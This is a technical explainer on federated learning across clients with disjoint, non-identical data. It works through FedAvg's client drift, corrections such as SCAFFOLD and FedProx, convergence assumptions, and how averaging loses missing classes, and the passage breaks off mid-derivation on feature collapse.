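# Federated learning across clients with disjoint, non-identical data: does the shared model capture variation that no single client holds?

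## What are federated learning and disjoint, non-identical data?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called *clients*, which may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends all or part of the changed copy to a coordinating computer, the *server*, which merges the copies into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term with mobile phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017).

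They left the data where they were partly for privacy and partly for quality. People write chat messages quite differently from Wikipedia articles, so a keyboard model learns more from the messages. Organisations have legal reasons too. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multinational company that serves users in many countries and often cannot bring their personal data together in one country. In all these cases the clients hold different data, often very different. How much of the total variation the shared model represents is an open question, and the hardest part concerns variation that no client holds alone.

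The definition of federated learning has changed. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, required that raw data stay with each client and that clients send only narrow updates, which the server combines immediately. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, dropped that requirement and instead defined the field by clients' control over who may run what on their data and how anonymous the results must be. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a system in which phones running Google's Gboard keyboard upload encrypted training data, which only a program that Google has published in advance can decrypt, inside secure server hardware. Data therefore no longer stay on the device in every system called federated learning. Research on skewed data mostly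 assumes the older arrangement, in which clients keep their data and exchange only models with the server.

### Federated averaging

Training runs in *rounds*. At the start of each round, the server picks some clients and sends them the current model's parameters, the numbers that define it. Each chosen client trains the model on its own data for a while and returns the updated parameters. The server averages these to get the shared model for the next round.

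The standard recipe is *federated averaging*, or FedAvg, and a little algebra makes clear what it does. Let there be $K$ clients, with $n_k$ examples on client $k$ and $n$ examples in all. Write $F_k(w)$ for the average loss (a measure of error) of a model with parameters $w$ on client $k$'s examples. McMahan and colleagues minimise

$$f(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}F_k(w),$$

which is exactly the average loss over all $n$ examples. Weighting by $n_k$ makes every example count the same, wherever it sits.

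Suppose that every client takes part and makes a single step of gradient descent, $w^k = w_t-\eta\nabla F_k(w_t)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The server's weighted average is then

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w^k=w_t-\eta\nabla f(w_t),$$

the same step that a single computer holding all the data would have taken. With one step per round, in other words, federated training and *pooled training* (training on everyone's data in one place) coincide. But every step costs a full exchange of the model, over connections that McMahan and colleagues put at a megabyte per second or less.

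FedAvg therefore lets each client take many steps before the server averages. A client that goes $E$ times through its $n_k$ examples in batches of $B$ takes $En_k/B$ steps; with 600 images, 5 passes and batches of 10, that makes 300 steps between one average and the next. Usually only a set $S_t$ of clients takes part in round $t$, and the weights, as Li and colleagues write them out, are shares of that set's data:

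$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{\sum_{j\in S_t}n_j}\,w^k_{t+1}.$$

If a round has two clients, one with 900 examples and one with 100, the first gets a weight of 0.9 in the average. The extra local steps make the result differ from pooled training when the clients' optima are not the same, because each copy of the model moves toward its own client's optimum (*client drift*).

It isn't obvious that averaging two neural networks should give anything useful. McMahan and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. They trained two networks on 600 images each, with no image in common. When the two started from different random parameters, the average was bad. When they started from the same random parameters, the average had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network had alone. FedAvg gives all clients a common starting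 point in every round, so the same intuition applies to it. (Both sets of 600 came from the same shuffled collection, though, so this experiment is about clients whose data are separate but alike.)

### Phones and institutions

Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device from cross-silo federated learning. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other gadgets, typically between a million and ten billion of them. The server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round and runs 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A phone joins only when it is idle, charging and on free wi-fi. Most phones take part at most once, and 5% or more of those in a round drop out before it ends. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are 2 to 100 organisations, which are almost always online and can take part in every round. The usual examples are hospitals training on medical records and banks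 training fraud detectors.

The difference affects whose data reaches the model. Avent and colleagues put the number of devices that contribute to one model at 100,000 to 10 million, so in a large population most phones contribute nothing, and an unusual user's data may never influence the average. The phones that do contribute aren't a random sample. They become eligible at night, local time, so at any given hour the server is training on phones at particular longitudes. But with a dozen hospitals, each one's peculiarities can enter the average every round.

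Institutions can also divide data by column. For example, a bank and a shop in the same city may have the same customers but know different things about them. Training a model on data divided this way is called *vertical* federated learning, and the parties exchange intermediate results instead of model parameters. Li and colleagues, like most researchers who study skewed data, work on the *horizontal* case, in which clients record the same kinds of features about different examples.

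### Disjoint in what sense?

People use "disjoint" for three properties of client data that don't imply one another.

In the weakest sense of "disjoint", clients share no records. *Federated Dataset Simulation* (Siomos, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) defines a federated dataset this way, with each example assigned to exactly one client. Real clients nearly always share no records or very few (a patient who visits two hospitals may have a file in each). But clients that share no records can still have similar data. McMahan and colleagues shuffled MNIST's 60,000 training images and dealt 600 to each of 100 clients, so no two clients shared an image, yet each had a random sample of the whole dataset.

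A stronger property is that clients share no classes. Suppose five clients split MNIST so that the first holds all the 0s and 1s, the second all the 2s and 3s, the third the 4s and 5s, the fourth the 6s and 7s, and the fifth the 8s and 9s. Each has roughly 12,000 training images and no examples of the other eight digits. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (Tsai, Yen and Chen, 2026) tests a less extreme version, with 100 clients that each hold 200 images of two digits, so many clients must hold the same digit. In the five-client version, only one client holds each digit, so if the client with the 6s and 7s misses a round, no client trains on those digits in that round.

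The third property concerns the inputs. The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce, and two clients have no common support if no input could have come from both. This can happen even when all clients have the same classes. Li and colleagues built a toy dataset, FCUBE, from points in a cube, with one label on each side of a plane through the middle. They cut the cube into eight smaller cubes and gave each of four clients two that are diagonally opposite through the centre. Each client then has equal amounts of both labels, but no two clients have data in the same region.

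Separate classes don't guarantee separate supports either. A hastily written 1 and a hastily written 7 can look the same, so the first and fourth clients in the five-client example overlap slightly. Clients' supports can also overlap in theory but not in practice. *Decentralized Learning of Generative Adversarial Networks from Non-iid Data* (Yonetani, Takahashi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates very dissimilar clients with two distinct bell curves. A bell curve is never exactly zero, so the two technically share all their support, but if they are far enough apart, neither client will in practice draw a point from the other's region. The practical overlap matters for training because a client with no data in a region has no local error there, so its training can damage the shared model's behaviour in that region without increasing the client's own loss.

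### Label, feature and quantity skew

Data are *non-identically distributed* (non-IID) when clients draw from different probability distributions. If client $i$ draws inputs $x$ with labels $y$ from $P_i(x,y)$, that distribution factors as either $P_i(y)P_i(x\mid y)$ or $P_i(x)P_i(y\mid x)$. The kinds of skew correspond to which factor differs between clients.

Under *label skew*, $P_i(y)$ varies between clients, which hold the classes in different proportions or lack some altogether. Specialised hospitals have many records of a few diseases, and almost all photographs of kangaroos come from Australia or from zoos. The five digit clients are an extreme case. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) measures label skew by adding up the absolute differences between a client's class proportions and the overall ones, then averaging over clients. The result ranges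 from 0 to 2. A client with half 0s and half 1s scores $2\times0.4+8\times0.1=1.6$ when all ten digits are equally common overall.

Under *feature skew*, clients hold the same classes but their examples look different. For example, two people may write the same word with different slants and stroke widths, or two hospitals may scan the same organ on different machines. Avent and colleagues distinguish changes in $P_i(x)$ from changes in $P_i(x\mid y)$, but most later authors use one name for both.

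*Quantity skew* is a difference in size alone. McMahan and colleagues made a client out of every Shakespeare role with at least two lines, 1,146 in all, and many had only a few lines while a few had a great many. (Real roles of course also differ in what they say.)

The same input can also have different correct labels on different clients, as when people in two regions finish the same sentence differently. A single shared model then cannot be right for everyone unless its input contains something that distinguishes the clients. Li and colleagues leave this case out, as does much of the literature.

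Real clients' data can combine these effects. Li and colleagues treated ten users in a dataset of advertisement clicks as clients and found both label skew and quantity skew. The survey *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024) found no agreed way of classifying or measuring skew. Of the papers it reviewed on label skew, 60.3% did not mention quantity skew, even when their way of splitting the data produced it.

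### Simulated and natural splits

Few datasets come with real client boundaries, so researchers usually take an ordinary dataset and split it among simulated clients. McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit, cut it into 200 *shards* of 300 images, and gave each of 100 clients two shards, so most clients had images of two digits. They called the split pathological and meant it as a stress test. Li and colleagues generalised it by picking $k$ classes at random for each client, then dividing each class's images equally among the clients that have that class.

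The other common method uses the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over ways of dividing a whole into shares. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew a class mix for each of 100 clients and gave each client 500 images in that mix from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each client's mix approaches the overall mix as the distribution's parameter $\alpha$ grows without limit, and narrows to a single class as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

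Li and colleagues instead draw, for each class, the share of its images that each client gets. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, give a sample draw for five clients: 0.15, 0.52, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.03. For a class with 5,000 images, the clients would get 750, 2,600, 500, 1,000 and 150. After this is repeated for every class, the clients usually differ in size as well as in class mix, which introduces quantity skew without setting it explicitly.

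The two conventions also define the stated number differently. Hsu and colleagues' Dirichlet parameters add up to $\alpha$, whereas in Li and colleagues' version each parameter equals the stated number. At 0.1, two images picked at random from one of Hsu and colleagues' clients share a class about 92% of the time. At 0.1 in Li and colleagues' version, with ten clients, two images picked at random from one class are on the same client about 55% of the time. With no skew, both figures would be 10%. So splits labelled "Dirichlet, 0.1" in two papers may not be equally difficult.

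These splits remain standard. In *Beyond Fixed Rounds*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared ten training methods on images of skin lesions, blood cells and colon tissue. They divided the images artificially among 100 clients, using a Dirichlet split, a split with two classes per client and a split into unequal sizes.

A *natural* split follows boundaries already in the data. FEMNIST, a handwriting collection, has one client per writer, medical collections have one per hospital, and McMahan and colleagues divided 10 million social-media posts by author among more than 500,000 clients. Such clients differ in several ways at once, whereas a Dirichlet split changes only how many images of each class a client gets. Within a class, all clients draw from the same pool, so a cat at one client looks like a cat at any other. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a Dirichlet split with a fixed $\alpha$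 tends to make training look faster, smoother and more accurate than it would be in deployment.

Siomos and colleagues split images among clients without using labels. They ran the images through a pretrained network that places similar images near each other, grouped them into as many clusters as there were clients, and gave each client one cluster. On Tiny-ImageNet with 20 clients, the average Fréchet distance between clients' image features was 201, compared with 49 for a Dirichlet split at 0.1 and 13 for a random split. The clients' class mixes also differed more than under the Dirichlet split. This is good evidence that Dirichlet splits miss much of the possible variation between clients. It's weaker evidence about real clients, since clustering pushes clients apart by design and hospitals may not differ that much.

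Li and colleagues defend simulation because it lets researchers adjust the skew, choose the number of clients, and get hold of data at all. Those are fair reasons, and they make simulated splits the right tool for studying the effect of a particular kind of skew. But accuracy on a Dirichlet split is measured under label skew, and it may not carry over to a group of hospitals with different scanners.

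### Three meanings of "variation that no single client holds"

The first meaning is the union of all clients' *modes*, where a mode is a distinct cluster or kind of example. If each digit counts as a mode, the five-client example has ten modes, and each client has two. A classifier that recognises all ten digits, or a generator that draws all ten, covers the union. For every mode, some client has thousands of examples, so no mode has to be inferred by combining clients' data. The difficulty is keeping all the modes when the server merges the models. Yonetani and colleagues pursue this goal with generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. Given one client with classes $c_1$ and $c_2$ and another with $c_2$ and $c_3$, they want a generator that makes all three. Some such attempts have worked,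 including *Training Federated GANs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2021), which trains one generator against a private discriminator at each site.

The second meaning is rare cases that become learnable only when clients train together. Forty hospitals might each have treated five patients with some unusual disease. Five cases are too few to learn from, but two hundred might be enough. Tsai and colleagues saw the general effect when they varied the size of their clients' datasets and found that training failed to produce a useful model below a certain size. In the digit example, each of the five clients could hold twenty images drawn with a pen that skips. Because these images are scattered across clients, the shared model has to learn something that none of the local models could have learned. A class that is rare overall because only one client holds it belongs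 with the union of modes if that client has plenty of examples.

The third meaning is new combinations of factors that no client has seen together. Suppose the client with the 0s and 1s writes with a thin pen and the client with the 8s and 9s writes with a thick marker. No client then has a thick 0. *PaDPaF* (2022) includes a similar experiment, in which MNIST digits were spread over eight clients. Each client's images were given a different visual alteration, and each client lacked half of the digit labels, so a digit missing from one client never appeared in that client's style. Pooled training is no longer an upper bound in cases like these. In the pen example, the pooled images would still include no thick 0, and a model can produce one only if it has learned to treat the digit and the stroke as separate things.

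## Does training on separate datasets aim at the same model as training on pooled data?

With one local step per round, it does, however different the clients are. The size-weighted sum of client losses is the pooled loss, so if every client takes part with all its data, each round reproduces a step of pooled training. In the five-client digit example, the client with the 0s and 1s sends a gradient that would make the model worse at the other eight digits. The other four clients' gradients counteract that part exactly as they would in a pooled batch. (Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each example's signals using the rest of its batch, breaks the equality, because an example's loss then depends on its neighbours.)

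Some models don't need repeated rounds of training. When the best parameters have an exact formula, as in least-squares regression, clients can send the sums that the formula needs, and the server can add them up to get the same parameters as training on pooled data. *DeepAFL* (2026) extends this idea to a deep network with closed-form weights and proves that those weights are identical to the pooled ones however the data are divided among clients.

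Two shortcuts make federated training aim at a different model than pooled training. The first is leaving clients out of a round. *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2025) points out that FedAvg implicitly assumes that every client takes part or that the server samples clients uniformly. If phones in one region take part twice as often as the rest, their examples count twice as much. The second shortcut is taking several local steps between averages, and its effect is easiest to see in a model with a single parameter.

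### Several local steps: a two-client example

Let client $k$ have the loss $F_k(w)=\tfrac12 a_k(w-c_k)^2$. Client $k$ would choose $w=c_k$ if it trained alone, and the curvature $a_k$ measures how strongly its data support that choice. In a regression on one feature, $a_k$ is the average squared value of the feature on client $k$, so it is larger for a client where the feature appears in more of the records.

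A gradient step multiplies the distance to $c_k$ by $1-\eta a_k$. After $E$ steps from the shared model $w$ (where $E$ now counts single steps, not passes through the data), client $k$ has

$$w^k=w-r_k(w-c_k),\qquad r_k=1-(1-\eta a_k)^E.$$

So $r_k$ is the fraction of the way to its own optimum that the client travels in one round. With weights $p_k=n_k/n$, the server's average is $w-\sum_k p_k r_k(w-c_k)$, which stops changing when the sum is zero. That happens at

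$$w_\infty=\frac{\sum_k p_k r_k c_k}{\sum_k p_k r_k}.$$

Patel, Glasgow and colleagues (2024) give the same formula for many parameters in *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning*, with matrices in place of the $a_k$. Replacing $r_k$ with $a_k$ in this formula gives the pooled optimum. At $E=1$, $r_k=\eta a_k$, so the $\eta$ cancels and the two are equal.

Now take two clients of equal size with $a=1$ and $4$, $c=0$ and $10$, and $\eta=0.1$. The pooled optimum is $(1\cdot0+4\cdot10)/(1+4)=8$.

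| Local steps $E$ | Client 2's share of the weight | Where averaging settles | Distance left after each round | Loss at client 1 | Loss at client 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 8.00 | 75% | 32.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 69% | 6.93 | 33% | 24.0 | 18.9 |
| 20 | 53% | 5.32 | 6% | 14.2 | 43.7 |
| no limit | 50% | 5.00 | 0% | 12.5 | 50.0 |

Client 2 has four times as much evidence about $w$, and pooled training gives it four times the weight. Given enough steps, though, each client reaches its own optimum, and no $r_k$ can exceed 1. The average then weights the clients' optima by dataset size alone, regardless of how much evidence supports each. Compared with pooled training, client 2's loss at 20 steps is more than five times as high, while client 1's is lower.

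This is worst for a specialist. Suppose one of 40 equally large clients has $a=1$ and $c=10$, and the other 39 have weak evidence, $a=0.01$, for $c=0$. Pooled training settles at 7.19. With 300 local steps, as in the earlier example of a client with 600 images, FedAvg settles at 0.90. The shared model loses most of the specialist's knowledge even though the specialist takes part in every round.

Averaging misses the pooled optimum only when clients differ in both $c$ and curvature $a$. If both clients in the table had $a=4$, the $r_k$ would be equal and averaging would settle at the pooled optimum, 5, for any $E$, even though their values of $c$ differ.

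FedAvg also introduces an error when clients take unequal numbers of steps. It usually has every client make the same number of passes over its own data, so larger clients take more steps. With 900 and 100 examples and batches of 10, one pass is 90 steps for the larger client and 10 for the smaller. If the learning rate is small and the curvatures are equal, the effective weights are proportional to $0.9\times90$ and $0.1\times10$, and the smaller client's share drops from 10% to about 1.2%. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020) proves that, with unequal steps, FedAvg converges to the optimum of a different objective, which can be arbitrarily far from the intended one.

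Raising $E$ also speeds up convergence. In the table, the distance to the settling point shrinks to 1% of its starting value in 17 rounds at $E=1$, five at $E=5$ and two at $E=20$. Charles and Konečný (2021), in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*, showed that for quadratic losses FedAvg is ordinary gradient descent on a substitute loss that is easier to minimise but has its minimum elsewhere. On their account, client drift therefore makes training converge faster, but to the wrong point.

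Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, worked out exactly how wrong the point can be. Let $\zeta$ be the root-mean-square size of the clients' gradients at the pooled optimum, let $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ bound the curvatures, and let $\chi$ be the ratio of the largest $r$ to the smallest. The greatest possible error is

$$\zeta\,\frac{a_{\max}-\chi a_{\min}}{2a_{\min}a_{\max}\sqrt{\chi}}.$$

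In the two-client example the gradients at 8 are $+8$ and $-8$, so $\zeta=8$. The formula gives an upper limit on the error of 1.16 at five steps and 2.68 at 20 steps, and the actual errors are 1.07 and 2.68. So the error in this example is about as large as it can be for clients with these curvatures and this much disagreement. Real groups of clients may have much smaller errors.

### How SCAFFOLD and FedProx change the example

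SCAFFOLD, which Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, introduced, corrects the direction of each local step. Every client keeps an estimate $h_k$ of its own gradient, and the server keeps the average $h$ of these estimates. The local step becomes

$$y\leftarrow y-\eta\left(\nabla F_k(y)-h_k+h\right).$$

The client subtracts its own typical gradient, $h_k$, and adds the typical gradient across all clients. After training, it updates $h_k$ using either its gradient at the model it received or the average of the gradients it computed during training. The second option takes less computation. The client then uploads the changes in $h_k$ and the model.

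In the example, suppose the estimates are exact at the start of the round. The correction then turns client $k$'s gradient into $a_k(y-w)+\nabla f(w)$, where $\nabla f(w)$ is the pooled gradient, so both clients' first steps equal the pooled step. At $w=8$ the pooled gradient is zero and neither client moves, so averaging settles at 8 for any number of local steps. With five steps per round, 20% of the distance to 8 remains after each round. With 20 steps, the average overshoots and lands on the other side of 8, at 41% of the previous distance, but it still converges. SCAFFOLD itself uses estimates from a client's previous round, which makes the example converge more slowly, but to the same point.

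*Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) describes the ideal correction as the one that cancels each client's gradient at the shared optimum. Here the ideal corrections are $-8$ for client 1 and $+8$ for client 2. The server has to learn these values, and clients have to store them between rounds. Hospitals can do this, but phones mostly can't because, as Avent and colleagues note, they keep nothing from one round to the next.

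FedProx needs no memory. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, add a penalty for leaving the shared model $w_t$, so that client $k$ minimises

$$F_k(w)+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w-w_t\rVert^2.$$

If client $k$ solves this exactly, it moves a fraction $r_k=a_k/(a_k+\mu)$ of the way to its own optimum. In the example, averaging settles at 5 for $\mu=0$, 6.15 for $\mu=1$, 7.59 for $\mu=10$ and 7.95 for $\mu=100$. The penalty never removes the error completely, and increasing it slows convergence. Reducing the distance to the settling point to 1% of its starting value takes five rounds at $\mu=1$, 23 at $\mu=10$ and 189 at $\mu=100$.

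FedProx therefore makes the same trade as choosing fewer local steps. With $\mu\approx2.87$ and exact local solutions, the example settles at 6.93, the same value as with five plain local steps. Wang proves more generally that, for quadratic losses, plain local steps and FedProx both achieve the smallest worst-case error for a given $\chi$ among all methods in which clients rescale their gradients by the same curvature-dependent rule. SCAFFOLD is not bound by this limit because each local step uses information about the other clients. FedProx's penalty does help with slow devices, since the server can use partly finished local work without letting a client stray too far.

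A simpler remedy, used in *Faster Federated Learning with Decaying Number of Local SGD Steps* (2023), is to start with many local steps and reduce them over time. In the example, the model would move quickly towards 5.32 and then more slowly to 8. Another is to train at two learning rates and extrapolate, an old numerical technique that *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging and Federated Richardson-Romberg* (2024) applies to FedAvg. With five local steps, the example settles at 6.93 for $\eta=0.1$ and at 7.48 for $\eta=0.05$. Doubling the second number and subtracting the first gives 8.04.

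### What the convergence theorems assume

FedAvg can reach the pooled optimum by itself if the learning rate shrinks. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* that its error then falls in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the total number of steps each client takes. They assumed that the curvature of every client's loss lies between two positive bounds and that the size and noise of the gradients are bounded. The result also holds when the server uses a random subset of clients in each round. They also showed that if the learning rate stays fixed, the final error can be at least proportional to $(E-1)\eta$. In the two-client example with five local steps, cutting $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the settling point from 6.93 to 7.90. But smaller steps also slow training, which offsets part of the benefit of local steps.

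How much heterogeneity slows training depends on how one measures it. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that even when every client takes part and gradients have no noise, FedAvg's error after $R$ rounds can be of order $G^2/R^2$, where $G$ measures how far clients' gradients differ. Their bound for SCAFFOLD has no such term, but it does contain the number of clients divided by the number taking part per round, which is small for a dozen hospitals and huge for a million phones.

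The FedProx theorem covers losses with many valleys, like those of neural networks, but it requires the clients' root-mean-square gradient to be at most $B$ times the pooled gradient. In the two-client example this ratio is 1.9 at $w=5$, 3.9 at $w=7$ and 33 at $w=7.9$, because the pooled gradient approaches zero near the optimum while the clients' own gradients don't. Li, Sahu and colleagues therefore require the bound only at points where the pooled gradient is above some threshold. A more accurate answer needs a lower threshold, which leads to a larger $B$ and so a larger penalty. The theorem also requires $B$ to be below the square root of the number of clients per round, so with ten clients per round it would already stop applying at $w=7$.

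None of this explains why FedAvg works as well as it does. Patel and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that computes all local gradients at the shared model and takes one large step. They proved that an accelerated version of this method is the best possible for convex losses under the usual assumption that client gradients are bounded at the pooled optimum. Local steps can't beat it in the worst case, even when the clients share an optimum. They conjecture that local steps do better when the clients' losses also have similar curvature, and they proved upper bounds that support this.

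FedAvg may not converge when a client's loss curves downwards. *FedPD* (2020) gives two clients the losses $\tfrac12x^2$ and $-\tfrac12x^2$, which average to zero everywhere, so any model is optimal. With more than one local step, the averaged model moves away from zero without limit; at $\eta=0.1$ and five steps, it grows by about 10% a round. The example is artificial, since the second client's loss has no minimum. In practice, longer local training often helps. *Debunking Optimization Myths in Federated Learning for Medical Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found this for FedAvg on two medical image tasks.

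### Learning what no client can learn alone

In the one-parameter example, no value of $w$ suits both clients, so the shared value is a compromise. *Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) says federated learning implicitly assumes that one model can fit every client's data, and argues that real applications often violate this assumption. When the assumption holds, averaging can combine completely separate knowledge from different clients.

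Patel and colleagues give a simple example of this. A model has two parameters. Client 1's loss depends only on the first and client 2's only on the second, so neither client could find the right model alone, however long it trained. In each round, one client moves a parameter towards its correct value while the other leaves it unchanged, so averaging covers at most half the remaining distance. At best, less than 0.1% of the original distance remains after ten rounds. The disjoint data slow training here but don't make the final model less accurate. If the server doubles the size of its own step, one round with long local training is enough.

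In general, a model that is optimal for every client at once does not change under any number of local steps, because no client can lower its loss by changing it. Large networks are more likely to have such a model because they can fit every client's examples. *Widening the Network Mitigates the Impact of Data Heterogeneity on FedAvg* (2025) proves that the effect of heterogeneity shrinks as a network gets wider. The proof relies on very wide networks behaving almost like linear models during training, so it is less clear what it implies for networks of ordinary width, whose features change a lot.

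Local steps can even find structure that one-step averaging misses. *FedAvg with Fine Tuning* (2022) proves this for a setting where each client has a regression problem with $d$ inputs, and all the correct solutions lie in a common subspace of much smaller dimension $k$. For instance, the output might depend on a hundred measurements only through two combinations of them, weighted differently for each client. A client training alone can learn only its own solution, which is one direction in the subspace. The model has a shared layer to learn the subspace and a final layer that weighs its outputs. FedAvg recovers the subspace with two or more local steps but not with one.

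This is because clients' final layers differ after the first local step, so later steps move the shared layer in different directions, which together cover the subspace. With a single local step, which is equivalent to pooled training, all clients use the same final layer. The drift that spoiled the one-parameter example therefore helps here. The result assumes exact gradients and a linear problem, and the benefit appears when each client afterwards adapts the model to its own data. This doesn't imply that the shared model itself predicts well for every client.

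How quickly a feature enters the average depends on how many clients have it. In an analysis of training on top of pretrained image-and-text models, *Federated Learning from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2024) finds that after $R$ rounds of $E$ steps the strength of a feature grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\chi_k}{K}\,R\,E,$$

where $K$ is the number of clients and $\chi_k$ (unrelated to Wang's $\chi$) is roughly how many of them share the feature. A feature that one client in ten has grows at a tenth of the speed of a feature common to all. Pooling would slow it down about as much, since only a tenth of the pooled examples would show it. The difference is that in federated training the other nine clients may also overwrite the feature between averages.

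There is some evidence that overwriting happens. *Federated Learning for Feature Generalization with Convex Constraints* (2026) conjectures that local training harms the shared model by changing features that already work for all clients. It finds that the 10% of parameters clients change most have larger weights and a higher gradient signal-to-noise ratio than the 10% they change least. This ratio measures how consistently different examples push a parameter the same way, and the paper treats a high ratio as a sign of features that generalise. But this is a correlation, and large, useful weights might receive larger updates in any training, including pooled training.

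## How much does averaging lose when clients hold different data, and what recovers it?

Client drift moves the shared model away from the pooled optimum, but the distance between their parameters doesn't measure how many diseases or digits the model stops recognising. Researchers usually measure that by testing the shared model on all classes together and comparing it with pooled training, or with federated training on identically distributed data. The loss ranges from nothing to almost everything, depending mainly on whether clients lack whole classes.

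McMahan and colleagues counted the rounds a network needed to reach 99% accuracy on MNIST. With 300 local steps per round, it needed 20 rounds when each client held a random sample of digits and 229 when most clients held only two of the ten digits. With one step per round, the two-digit split took 483 rounds. Skew therefore slowed FedAvg about elevenfold, but FedAvg still needed fewer rounds than averaging after every step.

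MNIST is an easy dataset, though. In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) gave each client a single class, and accuracy fell by up to 11 points on MNIST, 51 on CIFAR-10 and 55 on recordings of spoken keywords. Li, Diao and colleagues compared FedAvg, FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedNova, which rescales each client's update by its number of local steps, on several kinds of skew. On CIFAR-10, FedAvg reached about 70% accuracy with identical data, 50% with two classes per client and 10%, no better than guessing, with one. Unequal dataset sizes and added image noise reduced its accuracy very little. None of the four methods was best in every setting.

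### Why missing classes disappear

Much of the damage starts in the last layer of the network. A classifier computes one score per class, its *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_C$ into probabilities:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Training lowers the *cross-entropy* loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The gradient for each logit is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_c}=p_c-\mathbb{1}[c=y],$$

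where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so it raises the correct class's logit and lowers the rest. A class that a client lacks is never the correct one there. Its gradient is always $p_c$, which is positive, so every local example pushes its logit down.

Suppose the client with the 0s and 1s receives a shared model that gives every digit a probability of 0.1. On a batch that is half 0s and half 1s, the average gradient with respect to the logits is $+0.1$ for each of the eight missing digits and $-0.4$ for 0 and for 1. Training therefore lowers the logits of the missing digits, and the model soon stops predicting them. The gradient for a missing digit shrinks with its predicted probability $p_c$ but stays positive.

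Rare classes have a milder version of the problem. The average gradient on a class's logit is zero only when the model's average predicted probability for that class matches its frequency in the client's data, so training on each client moves the model toward that client's class frequencies. *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* (2026) describes a client with 3,954 skin-lesion images, 94.1% of them from one class, and no images of two of the eight classes. Training to convergence on that client's data would make the model give the common class an average probability of about 94%.

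*Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) measured how local training changed the shared model's accuracy on five clients after 400 rounds. Accuracy rose on each client's common classes, fell on its rare classes and dropped almost to zero on its missing ones. On CIFAR-10, FedAvg scored 26 points lower than with identically distributed data when each client held two class-sorted pieces of the dataset, and 14 points lower under a Dirichlet split with parameter 0.2.

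After hundreds of local steps, the server therefore averages one model that recognises 6s and 7s with four that have stopped predicting them.

### Forgetting between rounds

The shared model can also lose a class it had already learned. Aljahdali, Abdelmoniem and colleagues (2024), in *Flashback*, distinguish two stages at which this happens. In *local forgetting*, a client's training erases something the shared model knew at the start of the round. In *aggregation forgetting*, the averaged model does worse on a class than some of the client models that went into it. They suggest this may happen because the server averages parameter by parameter, although two networks can store the same feature in different parameters.

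Overall accuracy can hide forgetting. Suppose the client with the 6s and 7s misses a round, and accuracy on those two digits falls from 90% to 50% while accuracy on the other eight rises by 10 points each. Average accuracy hasn't changed. Aljahdali and colleagues therefore count only the drops:

$$\mathcal{F}_t=-\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\min\left(0,\;A_t^c-A_{t-1}^c\right),$$

where $A_t^c$ is the shared model's accuracy on class $c$ after round $t$. In this example $\mathcal{F}_t$ is 8 points.

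*Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning* (2021) trained FedAvg for 200 rounds, with ten randomly chosen clients in each, and measured forgetting as the gap between each class's peak and final accuracy. The gap widened as clients' data became more different, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Towards Fast and Stable Federated Learning* (2023) scored how much of each class a client's local training erased, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Classes that were missing or rare in the client's data scored close to 1, while common classes had negative scores because the model improved on them.

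When a dozen hospitals all take part in every round, only the local and aggregation losses within a round remain. With phones, most of the data are missing from any given round.

### Features that collapse

The layer before the logits represents each image as a vector of numbers, its *features*. In *dimensional collapse*, these vectors vary in only a few directions, so the network has fewer ways to tell images apart. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Dimensional Collapse in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, found that the more clients' data differ, the more the shared model's features collapse. They traced the collapse to the models that clients train locally.

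The gradient above suggests one reason. Let $h$ be the feature vector and $w_c$ the last layer's weights for class $c$, so that $z_c=w_c\cdot h$. The gradient that reaches the features is then

$$\sum_{c}\left(p_c-\mathbb{1}[c=y]\right)w_c.$$

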